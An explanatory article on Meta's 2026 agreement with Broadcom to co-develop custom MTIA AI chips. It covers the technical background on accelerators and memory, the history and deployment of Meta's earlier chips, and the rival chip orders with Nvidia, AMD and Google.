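# Meta's agreement with Broadcom on custom AI chips through 2029

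## The deal in brief and the terms needed to follow it

On 14 April 2026 Meta Platforms, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and Broadcom, a Californian designer of chips and networking equipment, announced that they would develop several more generations of Meta's own AI chip together. Meta calls these chips MTIA, short for Meta Training and Inference Accelerator, and runs them in its own data centres. The plans extend through 2029, according to TechSpot, and start with a commitment that Meta put at more than 1 gigawatt of hardware. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Broadcom Deepen Ties on Chips; Tan Departs Meta Board* (2026) describes the partnership as "multibillion-dollar". Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, was to leave Meta's board and advise Meta on chips instead. The deal gives Meta a supply of computing power that fits its own models and does not come from Nvidia or AMD,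 the usual sellers, while Broadcom gets a customer for several chip generations and the networking technology that connects them.

### General-purpose and custom accelerators

Running an AI model mostly means multiplying and adding numbers. The computer combines the numbers that represent a request with the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers set during training. An ordinary processor handles many kinds of instructions, a few at a time. An accelerator gives up much of that versatility to fit thousands of arithmetic units that work at once.

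The most common accelerator is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which Nvidia and AMD sell to many customers. Those customers run all kinds of models, so a GPU has to handle almost any computation, and each buyer pays for some features it never uses. An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) is designed for a narrow job, so it can be smaller and cheaper to make, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta doubles down on partnership with Broadcom on custom AI processors* (2026). Broadcom calls an accelerator that it builds for one customer an XPU.

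Tan argues that an XPU lets the customer put into hardware what a GPU does only in software, according to The National CIO Review's *Broadcom Details AI Backlog Growth and System-Level AI Delivery*. A recent MTIA chip illustrates this. On a GPU, the units that do the training arithmetic also manage the traffic between chips, and each job slows the other. Meta's chip has sixteen separate engines for the traffic, as Krishnamurthy and Bland (2026) described in *MTIA 300*. With both jobs running, large matrix multiplications lost less than 0.5% of their speed.

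The drawback is a large fixed cost. A company has to pay for the design, several rounds of revision and special software before it gets a useful chip, and it needs enormous volume to earn that money back. Analysts interviewed for Tech Brew's *Can custom AI chips challenge Nvidia?* (2025) thought only the biggest cloud and AI companies could do so. One of them, Alvin Nguyen of the research firm Forrester, said AI changes so fast that nobody should want to be tied to one technology for long. Meta acknowledges in *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026) that designers work from a forecast of what models will need, and that the chip often reaches production two years later, when the models may have changed.

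*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, a review by Patel and Singh (2026), concluded that custom chips are best for stable, high-volume work and that GPUs remain the flexible default. Meta has plenty of stable work because it ranks posts and advertisements for billions of people. Its language models change faster, so the case for running them on custom chips is less certain. Meta uses Nvidia GPUs, AMD GPUs and its custom MTIA chips side by side. According to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Meta and AMD engineers, this mix lets Meta buy whatever is cheapest at the time and withstand a shortage at any one supplier. It also lets Meta match each model to the hardware that suits it.

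### Training and the two stages of inference

Training sets a model's parameters by running the model on large amounts of data and repeatedly correcting it. Inference runs the finished model to answer a request. A training run can take weeks, but someone who asks a question expects a reply within seconds. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026) centre their account of what inference chips need on this difference.

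A language model runs inference in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it reads the prompt, which is made up of tokens (words or pieces of words). The chip can process all these tokens together because they are available from the start. In the second stage, called decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on the ones before it, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each one.

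Memory speed limits decode far more than arithmetic speed does. Llama 3 70B, one of Meta's language models, has 70 billion parameters, which fill 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. Nvidia's B200, a GPU that Meta uses, can read up to 8 terabytes a second from its memory and perform 2,250 trillion operations a second, according to Zhang and colleagues. To write one token for one user, the B200 has to read all 140 gigabytes, which takes 17.5 milliseconds. The arithmetic, one multiplication and one addition per parameter, takes about 0.06 milliseconds. So the chip can write at most 57 tokens a second for that user, and its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. The speed would nearly double with memory twice as fast but would barely change with twice as many arithmetic units.

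Engineers generalise this with the roofline model, a formula for the highest speed a chip can reach on a given task:

attainable speed = the smaller of P and B × I

Here P is the chip's peak arithmetic speed, B is its memory bandwidth (the bytes it can read per second), and I is the number of operations the task performs per byte read. The two limits are equal when I is P divided by B, which is about 280 operations per byte on the B200. Decode for a single user performs about one operation per byte, so memory bandwidth limits its speed. Prefill uses each parameter for every token of the prompt, so a 1,000-token prompt requires roughly 1,000 operations per byte, and arithmetic speed is the limit. For the Qwen3 model, *FengHuang* (2025) puts memory traffic per operation about 100 times higher in decode than in prefill.

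The division is a rule of thumb. A company can serve many users in one batch, so that the chip uses each parameter it reads for all of them. Simulations in *SPAD* (2025) showed decode moving towards the arithmetic limit when batches were large, and prefill moving towards the memory limit when the prompt was as short as 64 tokens, or very long. Batching doesn't reduce reads of the key-value cache, though. This cache stores intermediate results for every token of a conversation, and each user has a separate one that the chip rereads for every new token. For Llama 3 70B, Patel and Singh calculated a cache of 1.3 gigabytes at about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 gigabytes at 128,000. The longer cache and the 140 gigabytes of parameters together exceed the B200's 180 gigabytes of memory.

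Memory speed usually determines how fast a language model can generate text. Meta uses this to argue that GPU makers design mainly for the heaviest training jobs, so buyers who use those GPUs for inference often get less for their money.

### Ranking and recommendation

Language models are the newer part of Meta's work. In 2025, most of its inference still came from ranking and recommendation models, which choose the posts and advertisements each user sees, according to *Meta’s Second Generation AI Chip* (Coburn, Tang and colleagues, 2025). These models work in stages. A light model cuts millions of candidates to between 10,000 and 100,000, a second keeps a few hundred, and a heavier one puts those in their final order.

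These models need a lot of memory to represent individual users, posts and places. A user's account number has no arithmetic meaning (user 2,000 is not twice user 1,000), so the model looks it up in a table. Each row of the table holds a list of numbers, called an embedding, for one user, post or place. Training adjusts these numbers to help predict what people will click. One billion rows of 128 numbers, at two bytes a number, would take 256 gigabytes, more than a B200 can hold. The production models that Coburn and colleagues describe range from 50 gigabytes to 2 terabytes, and embeddings make up 90% of that.

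Each request reads only a few scattered rows, but the whole table has to be accessible. In training, engineers split the tables across many accelerators, which then have to exchange rows constantly. Krishnamurthy and Bland identify this exchange, rather than arithmetic, as the bottleneck in training recommendation models. A chip that suits these models therefore needs ample memory and fast links to other chips, and it may be a poor fit for a language model.

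### Memory, number formats and the making of a chip

High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, is the industry's main remedy for slow reads from memory. Manufacturers stack thin memory chips right beside the processor and link the two with a very wide connection. Ma and Patterson list a bandwidth of 128 gigabytes a second for a first-generation stack from 2013 and 2,048 for an HBM4 stack from 2026. An ordinary server memory module provides about 51. Taller stacks are harder to make, and the price per gigabyte of HBM rose 35% between 2023 and 2025. The International Energy Agency, which Patel and Singh cite, expects the shortage to last at least until the end of 2027. The shortage also affects Meta if its own accelerator uses HBM.

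Storing numbers in fewer bits also reduces the load on memory. Using 4 bits instead of 16 for each parameter of Llama 3 70B shrinks the total from 140 gigabytes to about 35 and raises the ceiling in the B200 example from 57 tokens a second to almost 230. But 4 bits can express only 16 different values. Large language models also produce a few intermediate values around a hundred times bigger than the rest, and a scale wide enough to include them rounds the ordinary values to nearly zero. The formats MX8 and MX4, which use about 8 and 4 bits per number, give each small block of numbers its own scale factor, so an outlier reduces precision only within its own block, though some precision is still lost. A quoted chip speed also means little without its format, since one of Meta's planned chips performs six times as many operations a second in MX4 as in a common 16-bit format.

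Chip makers name each generation of manufacturing technology, or process node, in nanometres. The names once referred to a measurement on the chip but now mostly mark the order of the generations, with smaller numbers meaning newer ones. Meta moved from a 7-nanometre process for its first MTIA chip to a 5-nanometre process for its second. The number of logic gates rose from 1.12 billion to 2.35 billion, on a piece of silicon only 13% larger.

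Designers can divide a chip into chiplets, small pieces of silicon that sit together in one package, and use the most advanced node only for the parts that justify its cost. They can also replace one chiplet in the next design and keep the others, which is how Meta hopes to release a new chip roughly every six months. This approach makes the package important, because it has to connect the chiplets and the HBM with very dense wiring. In common designs, the chiplets and HBM sit side by side on a wired base called an interposer. Broadcom also offers a technology that stacks some chiplets on top of each other.

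Meta sets the requirements, based on its knowledge of its own models, and designs the chip with Broadcom, which contributes its XPU technology, packaging and networking. Outsiders cannot easily tell how the two companies divide the design work. Meta calls MTIA "homegrown", while IEEE ComSoc (2026), in an article that draws on a Reuters report, lists Broadcom as the design supplier. The same article lists Samsung as the memory supplier. Broadcom is "fabless", meaning that other companies manufacture its chips. TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company), which also makes chips for Nvidia, manufactures the Meta chip. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) judged TSMC's packaging lines a tighter constraint than its silicon production. It estimated that Nvidia had roughly 60% of TSMC's packaging capacity and Broadcom about 15%.

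### Links, costs and gigawatts

A large model usually needs more than one accelerator. Scale-up links join a group of accelerators so closely that they work as one machine, and scale-out links join those machines into a cluster. On Meta's MTIA 300, the scale-up links carry up to 1 terabyte a second within a rack, and the scale-out links carry 200 gigabytes a second between racks. Engineers therefore try to keep the parts of a model that exchange the most data inside one scale-up group. The agreement includes Broadcom's Ethernet equipment because large models depend on these links.

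The price of a single chip is a poor guide to which system is the better buy, because each system has so many other parts. Coburn and colleagues found that a Meta server with 24 second-generation MTIA chips performed about as well as one with eight GPUs, so each GPU did the work of about three MTIA chips. The relevant comparison for Meta is total cost of ownership, which is the purchase price plus the cost of power, cooling and upkeep over the life of the hardware.

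Companies now announce their orders in gigawatts of compute. A gigawatt is a billion watts, and a gigawatt of compute is the amount of AI hardware that draws that much electricity when it runs. They use this unit partly because the electricity supply often limits how much equipment a data centre can hold, and partly because chips now differ too much for a chip count to be a useful measure. The second MTIA chip is rated at 85 watts, while Meta runs its B200s at 750 watts and AMD's MI350X, a competing GPU, at 1,000. An order in gigawatts shows how much power the buyer must find, but the amount of computing it provides depends on how efficient the chips are.

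## Meta's first AI chips, up to 2025

Meta began designing AI chips because its recommendation models kept outgrowing the hardware it could buy. Until 2022 it ran most of its AI work on ordinary processors (CPUs), which do such work poorly, according to the Reuters investigation *Inside Meta's scramble to catch up on AI* (Cyprus Mail, 2023). Complex models might take too long to return results on CPUs, so the company, then named Facebook, had started adding accelerators to its servers, according to *First-Generation Inference Accelerator Deployment at Facebook* (2021). For a time it used Intel's NNP-I inference chip heavily, Patel and Wong reported in *Meta Custom Silicon* (2023).

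The models soon outgrew the Intel chip as well, and Meta turned to GPUs, which were fast enough but expensive to run. In 2023, The Next Platform quoted Meta engineer Joel Coburn as saying that the GPUs' efficiency on Meta's real models stayed low "despite significant software optimizations".

### The first chip and the cancelled rollout

Meta designed its own inference chip in 2020 and announced it in May 2023 as MTIA v1, which it now calls MTIA 100. According to Meta's *MTIA v1* (2023), the chip has 64 processing elements in an eight-by-eight grid. Each element contains two small processor cores, 128 kilobytes of memory and several specialized units. Meta can run one job on the whole grid or divide the grid among several jobs.

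The second chip kept this arrangement, and Coburn and colleagues describe how its units work together. To multiply two matrices, an element first copies the numbers into its own memory. One unit holds part of the first matrix in place while the second matrix streams past it. Another unit adds up the products, and a third applies whatever function comes next in the model. The cores issue the commands, and the data passes directly between units. An element can also send its partial sums to a neighbour, so several elements can share a large multiplication.

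MTIA 100 uses 25 watts. The Next Platform calculated that a server with twelve of them draws 780 watts in total, while a single H100, Nvidia's leading GPU at the time, draws 700.

Meta presented the design in 2023 at ISCA, a leading conference on computer architecture. It also published a comparison of the chip with the Intel accelerator and a GPU on five recommendation models, measuring how much arithmetic each chip did per watt. MTIA 100 was more efficient on the simple and medium models overall. On the most complex model it performed 0.061 trillion operations a second per watt, less than half the GPU's 0.129. Meta attributed this to software, saying programmers had spent much longer tuning GPUs for large matrices. Patel and Wong learned that the GPU was probably from Nvidia's older Ampere generation, and judged that MTIA 100 would lose to newer Nvidia chips on most of these models.

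By the time of the announcement, Meta had given up on using its first inference chip widely. Two people told Reuters that by 2021 the combination of CPUs and a custom chip was slower and less efficient than GPUs, which could also run more kinds of models. Meta had planned a large rollout of the custom chip for 2022, but executives cancelled it and ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs instead. Reuters later reported that the chip had "flopped" in a small test deployment (Taipei Times, 2025).

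The change of course required new data centres as well as new chips. GPUs draw more power than CPUs, give off more heat and have to sit close together, so the new buildings needed liquid cooling and 24 to 32 times the networking capacity. Meta paused or cancelled data centres in four locations, and the overhaul added about $4 billion a quarter to its capital spending.

The cancelled chip was almost certainly MTIA 100, though the 2023 investigation did not name it. A Reuters report carried by TechCentral in February 2024 described the cancelled chip as the first version of the MTIA line, and TechInsights' *Meta AI Chip Targeted Recommenders* also treats the two as the same chip. In March 2025, however, Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, said that executives considered the "first-generation inference chip" for recommendations a "big success". Cox may have meant the second MTIA chip, since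 that was the first to reach wide use. Coburn and colleagues call MTIA 100 "experimental".

### MTIA 200 and its unusual memory

TechCentral reported that Meta would deploy a successor during 2024, under the internal name Artemis. Meta announced it that April. Engineers first called it MTIA 2i, and Meta now calls it MTIA 200. It has the same eight-by-eight grid, but each element has more memory and does more arithmetic. These are the specifications that Meta (2024) published for the two chips:

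| | MTIA 100 | MTIA 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | 800 MHz | 1.35 GHz |
| Power rating | 25 watts | 90 watts |
| 16-bit operations per second | 51.2 trillion | 177 trillion |
| Memory in each processing element | 128 kilobytes | 384 kilobytes |
| Shared on-chip memory | 128 megabytes | 256 megabytes |
| Speed of shared on-chip memory | 0.8 terabytes a second | 2.7 terabytes a second |
| External memory | 64 gigabytes | 128 gigabytes |
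| Speed of external memory | 176 gigabytes a second | 204.8 gigabytes a second |

Sources differ slightly on the chip's power rating. Maddury and Kansal (2024), in Meta's slides for the Hot Chips conference, also give 90 watts, while Coburn and colleagues give 85 watts and put typical use at 65. Meta designed the chip to run at 1.1 gigahertz but decided late on to raise the speed to 1.35, after testing about 3,000 chips at higher speeds and finding almost no increase in failures at 1.35. The faster clock raised throughput by 5% to 20% and also increased power use.

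MTIA 200 uses LPDDR, a low-power type of memory common in laptops, for its external memory instead of HBM. LPDDR costs less and uses less power, but at 204.8 gigabytes a second it is about a fortieth as fast as the memory of Nvidia's B200. Meta compensates with a large amount of SRAM, a fast type of memory on the chip. The shared SRAM is thirteen times as fast as the LPDDR but holds only 256 megabytes.

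According to the roofline formula, a task has to perform about 65 operations for each byte it reads from SRAM to use all of the chip's 16-bit arithmetic speed, but about 860 for each byte it reads from LPDDR. Few tasks could perform 860, so the chip's performance depends heavily on keeping data in SRAM.

Recommendation models suit this arrangement better than their size suggests, because most of their data is in embedding tables. The layers that do the arithmetic are small and reuse the same data, and Meta's engineers got more than 95% of those layers' memory reads from SRAM. Even for the tables, which are hundreds of times larger than the SRAM, 40% to 60% of reads came from SRAM. Software sets the batch size, which is the number of requests the chip processes together. If the batch is too large, the intermediate results no longer fit in SRAM and the chip slows down sharply.

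MTIA 200 is poorly suited to language models. Coburn and colleagues tested it with Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model with 7 billion parameters. The chip processed the prompt and generated the first token within the target of 600 milliseconds, but it missed the 60-millisecond target for each later token. Generating a token requires reading all the parameters, which fill 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the chip's LPDDR memory takes about 68 milliseconds to deliver them. Meta designed MTIA 200 before ChatGPT made language models a priority. Its chips from MTIA 300 onwards use HBM, a faster type of memory, and the later ones target language models.

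### The comparison with GPUs

Unlike most chip designers, Meta could test its chip on real users. Its engineers wrote software that ran the same trained model on either MTIA 200 or a GPU, then split live traffic between the two in the same data-centre regions. They compared response times, errors, prediction accuracy and advertising revenue. The quality of the recommendations was comparable, and MTIA 200 met the speed targets.

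For the models that Meta moved to the chip, the total cost of ownership was 44% lower on average than with GPUs, so Meta got about 1.8 times as much work per dollar. Across nine production models, that figure ranged from 1.33 to 2.1 times and was highest for simple models.

The two chips were much closer in energy efficiency. MTIA 200 did between 0.8 and 1.2 times as much work per watt as the GPU, and was worse on four of the nine models. Coburn and colleagues attribute this to the GPU makers' much longer experience in reducing power use. Most of the saving therefore came from cheaper hardware, and a company whose main shortage was electricity would have gained little by switching.

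The 44% figure warrants caution. All the measurements are Meta's own, and its engineers published ratios rather than costs. They did not name the GPU or say whether the figure includes the large fixed cost of designing the chip.

The figures also reflect a lot of work on the models. One of Meta's five most important recommendation models, which brings in a significant share of its advertising revenue, at first did half as much work per dollar on MTIA 200 as on a GPU. Eight months later it did 1.8 times as much. Meanwhile, other engineers kept improving the model's predictions, and the arithmetic it needed per sample grew nearly sevenfold.

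Some of the work involved fitting the model to the chip. One proposed improvement would have tripled the amount of embedding data going into the model's main network. The intermediate results would no longer have fitted in SRAM, and throughput would have fallen by 90%. The engineers added two small layers instead, which improved predictions by a similar amount and stayed within SRAM. Meta can make such changes because it controls both the model and the chip. It has too many models to tune each one by hand, so it built software to automate much of the tuning.

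The chip's small size helped Meta handle uneven user demand, a benefit the company had not expected. Meta has to keep spare capacity for the peaks, and large GPUs waste more of that capacity when they are partly idle. MTIA 200 performed 5% to 90% better in production than in tests with replayed traffic, and Coburn and colleagues give the uneven demand as one reason.

### Problems in deployment

The chip's cheap LPDDR memory has no built-in error correction. The chip's memory controller can correct errors instead, but this slows the chip, and Meta began deployment before deciding whether to turn correction on. Of an initial 1,700 servers, 24% had memory errors, usually on a single card.

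The engineers then introduced errors on purpose to measure the harm. One wrong bit in an embedding table, or in the index the chip uses to find a row, could ruin the output. They considered protecting only the most sensitive data, but could not find a good balance between speed and safety. Checking for errors in software was too slow. They also considered tolerating the errors, since a recommendation is only a statistical guess, but the product teams expected too many false alarms and too much risk to revenue. Meta switched on full error correction, which reduced throughput by 10% to 15%. The 44% saving already accounts for this loss.

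Another fault appeared only under heavy load. About 1% of servers in a stress test lost contact with an MTIA chip, as did about 0.1% of production servers running certain models. The chip's control unit was waiting for data from the server's main memory, but that data was stuck behind earlier transfers that could not finish until the control unit completed another task. Meta fixed this with a firmware update that moved the data into the chip's own SRAM, so the control unit no longer had to wait for the server.

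Owning the design made such repairs quicker. Meta released 23 firmware updates across its MTIA servers in 2024, compared with one or two a year for GPUs from outside suppliers. It also found that it had reserved too much electricity, and after six months in production it cut each rack's power budget by nearly 40%.

Two of MTIA 200's features proved less useful than its specifications suggested. The chip can skip certain parameters that equal zero, which doubles its peak speed, but Meta rarely uses this because forcing enough parameters to zero makes the recommendations less accurate. The arithmetic units also run twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, but most models stay at 16-bit precision. Converting the numbers takes time, and the gain for a whole model was often only a few per cent. The highest speed in Meta's specifications, 708 trillion operations a second, depends on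 both features. The 177 trillion in the table is a better guide to the chip's speed in practice.

Meta still deployed the chip quickly. It said in April 2024 that it had gone from the first working silicon to serving users in 16 regions in under nine months. By March 2026, Meta reported that it had put hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips into production. The early chips are small, so they provide less computing power than the same number of GPUs. If Meta had 300,000 MTIA 200s, they would do the work of about 100,000 of the GPUs in its comparison. At 85 watts each, they would draw about 26 megawatts, less than 3% of the gigawatt with which the Broadcom agreement starts. Meta was also still buying many GPUs, and planned to have computing power equal to 600,000 H100s by the end of 2024.

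### The first training chip and Broadcom's role

After cancelling the 2022 rollout, Meta planned a more ambitious chip that could train models as well as run them. Reuters reported in 2023 that Meta expected to finish the project around 2025. In March 2025, two people told Reuters that Meta had begun a small test deployment of its first in-house training chip, according to the Taipei Times.

The test followed the chip's first tape-out, when a company sends a finished design to a factory to make the first chips. A tape-out typically costs tens of millions of dollars and takes three to six months. If the chip does not work, the company must find the fault and pay for another tape-out. TSMC was making the chip, and Meta intended to increase production if the test went well. Meta's executives hoped to use the company's own chips for training by 2026, first for recommendation models and later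 for generative AI. Starting with recommendation models was cautious, since Meta knew them best and already had an inference chip that worked for them.

The chip under test was probably MTIA 300, which Meta (2026) describes as its first chip optimised for training recommendation models. Meta had it in production for that purpose by March 2026. TrendForce's *Meta Reportedly Tests in-house AI Chip on TSMC's 5nm* (2025) relayed a report in the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times, which called the chip "MTIA v2", a name easily confused with MTIA 200. The newspaper expected mass production in 2026 and said the chip would use CoWoS, TSMC's technology for packaging chips together with HBM. MTIA 200 has no HBM, so the description fits a later chip better.

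Broadcom's role in Meta's chips became public gradually. In May 2023, Patel and Wong reported that Broadcom had helped design Meta's video-processing chip, which Meta had presented as its own work. Meta's announcements of MTIA 100 in 2023 and MTIA 200 in 2024 did not mention Broadcom. In March 2025, ETCentric's *Meta Tests New AI Accelerator Chip Designed with Broadcom* named the company as co-designer of the training chip. TrendForce reported that Broadcom supplied intellectual property, which in this industry usually means ready-made circuit designs that a customer builds into its own chip.

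A year later Meta wrote that it had developed the MTIA family, which includes the first two chips, "in close partnership with Broadcom".

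## February and early March 2026: large outside orders and doubts about MTIA

Between 17 and 26 February 2026, Meta announced very large chip orders from Nvidia and AMD, and a news report described a third arrangement, with Google. Around the same time, journalists reported that MTIA was running late and that Meta had dropped its most advanced training chip. Meta seemed to be repeating 2022, when it cancelled the rollout of its own chip and bought Nvidia GPUs instead. Zuhair recalled in *Meta ‘Sprays Out’ Four MTIA AI Chips in Two Years* that in March everyone had thought Meta's custom chip efforts were dead. But the journalists' reports mainly concerned chips for training, and Meta was already using MTIA widely for inference.

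### Nvidia: "millions" of processors at an undisclosed price

Meta and Nvidia announced a multi-year partnership on 17 February. Bloomberg's *Meta Deepens Nvidia Ties With Pact for ‘Millions’ of Chips* (2026) reported that Meta would deploy "millions" of Nvidia processors over the next few years, including the current Blackwell generation and the next one, Vera Rubin. Meta already accounted for about 9% of Nvidia's revenue. Neither company disclosed the terms, but SiliconANGLE's *Meta agrees to buy millions more AI chips from Nvidia* (2026) reported that analysts put the deal's value in the tens of billions of dollars.

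The number of GPUs is unclear. SiliconANGLE wrote of millions of Vera Rubin GPUs and a similar number of Grace CPUs, Nvidia's ordinary processors, while Bloomberg wrote only of "millions" of processors in general. Meta's announcement (2026) does not include a chip count, a figure in gigawatts or an end date, so outsiders cannot tell how much Meta is obliged to buy.

Servers usually pair a CPU, which manages the system, with several GPUs, which do the arithmetic. Under the agreement, Meta will also run Nvidia's Grace CPUs in servers without GPUs, which Nvidia said no other company had done, and will add the newer Vera CPUs in 2027. Meta is also adopting Nvidia's Spectrum-X Ethernet equipment, which competes with Broadcom's, and Nvidia's technology for keeping WhatsApp data confidential while AI models process it.

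Meta wrote that the hardware would serve its "core business" as well as AI training and inference, and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, mentioned Meta's recommendation systems. MTIA is mainly used for those systems, which is one reason the order looked like a bad sign for Meta's own chips.

### AMD: one firm gigawatt out of six

A week later Meta and AMD announced an agreement for "up to 6 gigawatts" of AMD's Instinct GPUs. AMD (2026) expected to begin shipping the first gigawatt in the second half of 2026, and Bloomberg's *Meta to Spend Billions of Dollars on AMD Gear, Buy Stock* (2026) reported that the deal would run for five years from then. Meta had previously installed hundreds of megawatts of AMD's GPUs, so six gigawatts would be a large increase.

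Most of the AMD order is optional, however. The binding commitment covers only the first gigawatt, according to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to the US securities regulator.

Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, put the revenue at "double digit billions per gigawatt" on a call with analysts, according to the transcript from AMD (2026), and declined to be more exact. News reports gave very different totals. Reuters' *Meta to Spend Billions to Rent Google AI Chips* (2026) gave up to $60 billion, while Fortune (2026) gave up to $100 billion, or about $17 billion per gigawatt. Su's description implies at least $10 billion per gigawatt, which would make the firm part of the order worth at least $10 billion and all six gigawatts worth at least $60 billion, the figure Reuters gave as the maximum.

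AMD also gave Meta a warrant, the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, roughly 10% of the company, at one cent each. Meta would pay only $1.6 million for all of them, but it has to earn them in stages. It earns the first batch once AMD has shipped the first gigawatt, and the last only when Meta has bought all six. AMD's share price also has to reach set levels, rising to $600 for the last batch. Even after earning a batch, Meta has to meet certain technical and commercial conditions before it can buy the shares.

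Under AMD's *Warrant to Purchase Shares of Common Stock* (2026), Meta loses the right to any shares it has not earned by 23 February 2031. Five years of deliveries starting in the second half of 2026 would end some months after that date, so Meta would have to buy slightly faster than the announced pace to earn all the shares. At $600 a share, the full 160 million would be worth $96 billion, comparable to the total cost of the chips.

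The warrant is in effect a volume discount at the expense of AMD's other shareholders, since each new share reduces their part of the company. On the call, Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, estimated that AMD was giving away about $30 billion in stock to earn $30 billion to $35 billion in net income, and asked Su why a good product needed such an incentive. Su replied that the deal would raise AMD's earnings and that deployment on this scale would improve its software for other customers too. Timothy Arcuri of UBS said the terms looked the same as those AMD had given OpenAI. That suggests the warrant reflects AMD's need to win large customers from Nvidia more than any emergency at Meta. But the warrant gives Meta a reason to buy AMD chips beyond the first gigawatt, in the same years for which Meta was planning new MTIA generations.

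The first gigawatt will use a custom version of AMD's MI450 GPU. Su said the two companies started from Meta's highest-volume workloads and rearranged AMD's existing chiplets to suit them. This compromise between a standard GPU and a fully custom chip takes less time than designing an ASIC, and Jean Hu, AMD's finance chief, said it needed no additional tape-out.

In July, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Meta's version of the AMD MI450 has half the computing silicon and half the HBM stacks of the standard chip, and that Meta's recommendation teams had chosen it for their own models (Ma, Xie and Martin-Prin, 2026, *Meta’s Infrastructure Team Needs A Culture Reset*). SemiAnalysis considered this choice a serious mistake because it makes the chip much less useful for language models. If SemiAnalysis is right about the chip's purpose, the AMD order competes with MTIA more directly than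 the Nvidia order does.

### Google: a reported rental

On 26 February the technology news site The Information reported that Meta had agreed to rent Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), custom AI chips that Google develops with Broadcom and offers through its cloud service. Reuters, which attributed the report to a person involved in the talks, said the contract runs for several years and is worth billions of dollars. Meta would use the chips to train and run its next language models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google and Meta reportedly strike new, multibillion-dollar AI chip deal* (2026). The Decoder's *Meta signs multi-billion dollar deal to rent Google's TPUs* added that Meta was considering buying TPUs for its own data centres from 2027.

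Meta and Google declined to comment to Reuters. In June, The Information's *Meta Bought Rivos to Accelerate Its AI Chip Push. It Isn’t Working* stated as fact that Meta was paying Google and Amazon to use their chips. The rental is therefore likely, but all these accounts originate from one news organisation, and nobody has published the number of chips or the price.

The rental suggested that Meta's own chips were not ready for its largest language models. It did not suggest that Meta had turned against custom chips in general, since the TPU is itself a custom chip. Google had been developing TPUs for more than a decade, while Meta had begun designing chips only in 2020.

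### The reports about MTIA

Doubts about the programme had begun before the orders. In January the analyst Jeff Pu wrote that Meta seemed to be scaling back its custom chips and turning to AMD rather than Google, according to *Meta scraps advanced AI training chip after design roadblocks* (Çıtak, 2026). If the report of the TPU rental is correct, Pu was wrong about Google at least.

When Meta announced the Nvidia deal, the Financial Times, citing anonymous sources, reported that MTIA faced "technical challenges and rollout delays", as quoted by TechSpot. SiliconANGLE took this to refer to the new training chips and inferred that the training chip Meta had planned to introduce widely in 2026 might be late.

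The most specific report came at the end of February from Jyoti Mann, Wayne Ma and Qianer Liu of The Information. It drew on six people familiar with the matter, according to GMT8 Press' *Major obstacles encountered in Meta's self-developed chip project* (2026). They said that Meta had stopped work the week before on its most advanced chip for training AI models because of design problems, had told its infrastructure staff, and was turning to a less complex chip.

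King of Computer Media's *Meta’s dream of self-developed chips has been shattered* (2026) gives a more detailed, second-hand account. It says that Meta first abandoned one version of a chip called Iris, then started a more ambitious chip, Olympus, and cancelled that too. The account contradicts itself in places, for example by calling Iris a training chip and later an inference chip.

The two designs differed in how programmers would use them. Iris is a SIMD ("single instruction, multiple data") chip, in which one instruction acts on a whole row of numbers at once. This keeps the hardware simple, but the software has to arrange the numbers in suitable rows. Olympus was to be a SIMT ("single instruction, multiple threads") chip, like Nvidia's GPUs. A programmer writes instructions for a single small task, and the hardware runs many copies of it together, even when some of them need to do something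 different. AI researchers already write training software this way, but SIMT hardware is harder to build.

Olympus was to use technology from Rivos, a chip start-up that Meta bought in 2025. The technology was compatible with CUDA, Nvidia's widely used programming software. One person who worked on Meta's chips doubted that the company could match Nvidia, because development took too long, the design was very complex and its power use was hard to control. Managers also worried that unfinished software or production problems could delay Meta's new models while the company was trying to catch up with OpenAI and Google.

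Meta needed other hardware for 2026 even if Olympus had gone well. It had hoped to finish the design in the last quarter of 2026, and production would have taken at least nine months more, so no Olympus chips would have arrived before the second half of 2027. This makes it less likely that Meta placed the February orders because Olympus had failed. The cancellation matters more for the later years of the AMD agreement, when Olympus might have been an alternative.

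The cancellation also affected Broadcom, though it is unclear whether it helped or hurt. Analysts at Wedbush Securities thought it was good for Nvidia and AMD and mixed for Broadcom, which might lose custom chip work. Ma and colleagues point out that buying Rivos gave Meta the means to manage the manufacturing and testing of its chips without a partner such as Broadcom. But after cancelling Olympus, Meta kept its existing chip architecture for several more generations. It had developed that architecture with Broadcom, so the failure of Olympus may have made Meta more dependent on Broadcom.

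### How the reports held up

Later reporting supports the central claim about Olympus. In June The Information, which had spoken to 11 current and former employees, wrote that Meta had halted the chip and switched to another, Phoebe, which could handle only smaller training jobs. Meta was also giving up on training its largest models entirely on its own chips, and the four other chips in its plan were for inference.

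Meta had also delayed Phoebe, moving the date for sending the design to the factory from the first quarter of 2027 to the second. By July, Ma and colleagues put that date in 2028. They attributed the end of Olympus to an overambitious package and system design and to software that was far from ready. Their account is not fully independent of the first report, because Wayne Ma's name is on both.

A Meta spokesperson told The Information in June that the chip programme was "executing strongly" and that fast changes in AI models had forced the company to "regularly evolve" its plans. The spokesperson described the flexibility over Phoebe's features as standard in the industry. In the replies that The Information printed, no one denied that Meta had cancelled Olympus.

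The broader claim that MTIA as a whole had stalled was less accurate. MTIA 300 was in production by March 2026, so even if Meta's first training chip was late, it still met its 2026 target. Iris also survived in some form. Quartz (2026), citing an internal memo that Reuters had seen, reported that Meta planned to begin manufacturing it in September.

### The replies of 4 March

Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, told a Morgan Stanley technology conference on 4 March that Meta had used custom chips most widely for ranking and recommendation because some of its work was "very customized to us". The company still planned to develop processors that could train future AI models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Plans to Develop Custom Chips to Train Its AI Models* (2026).

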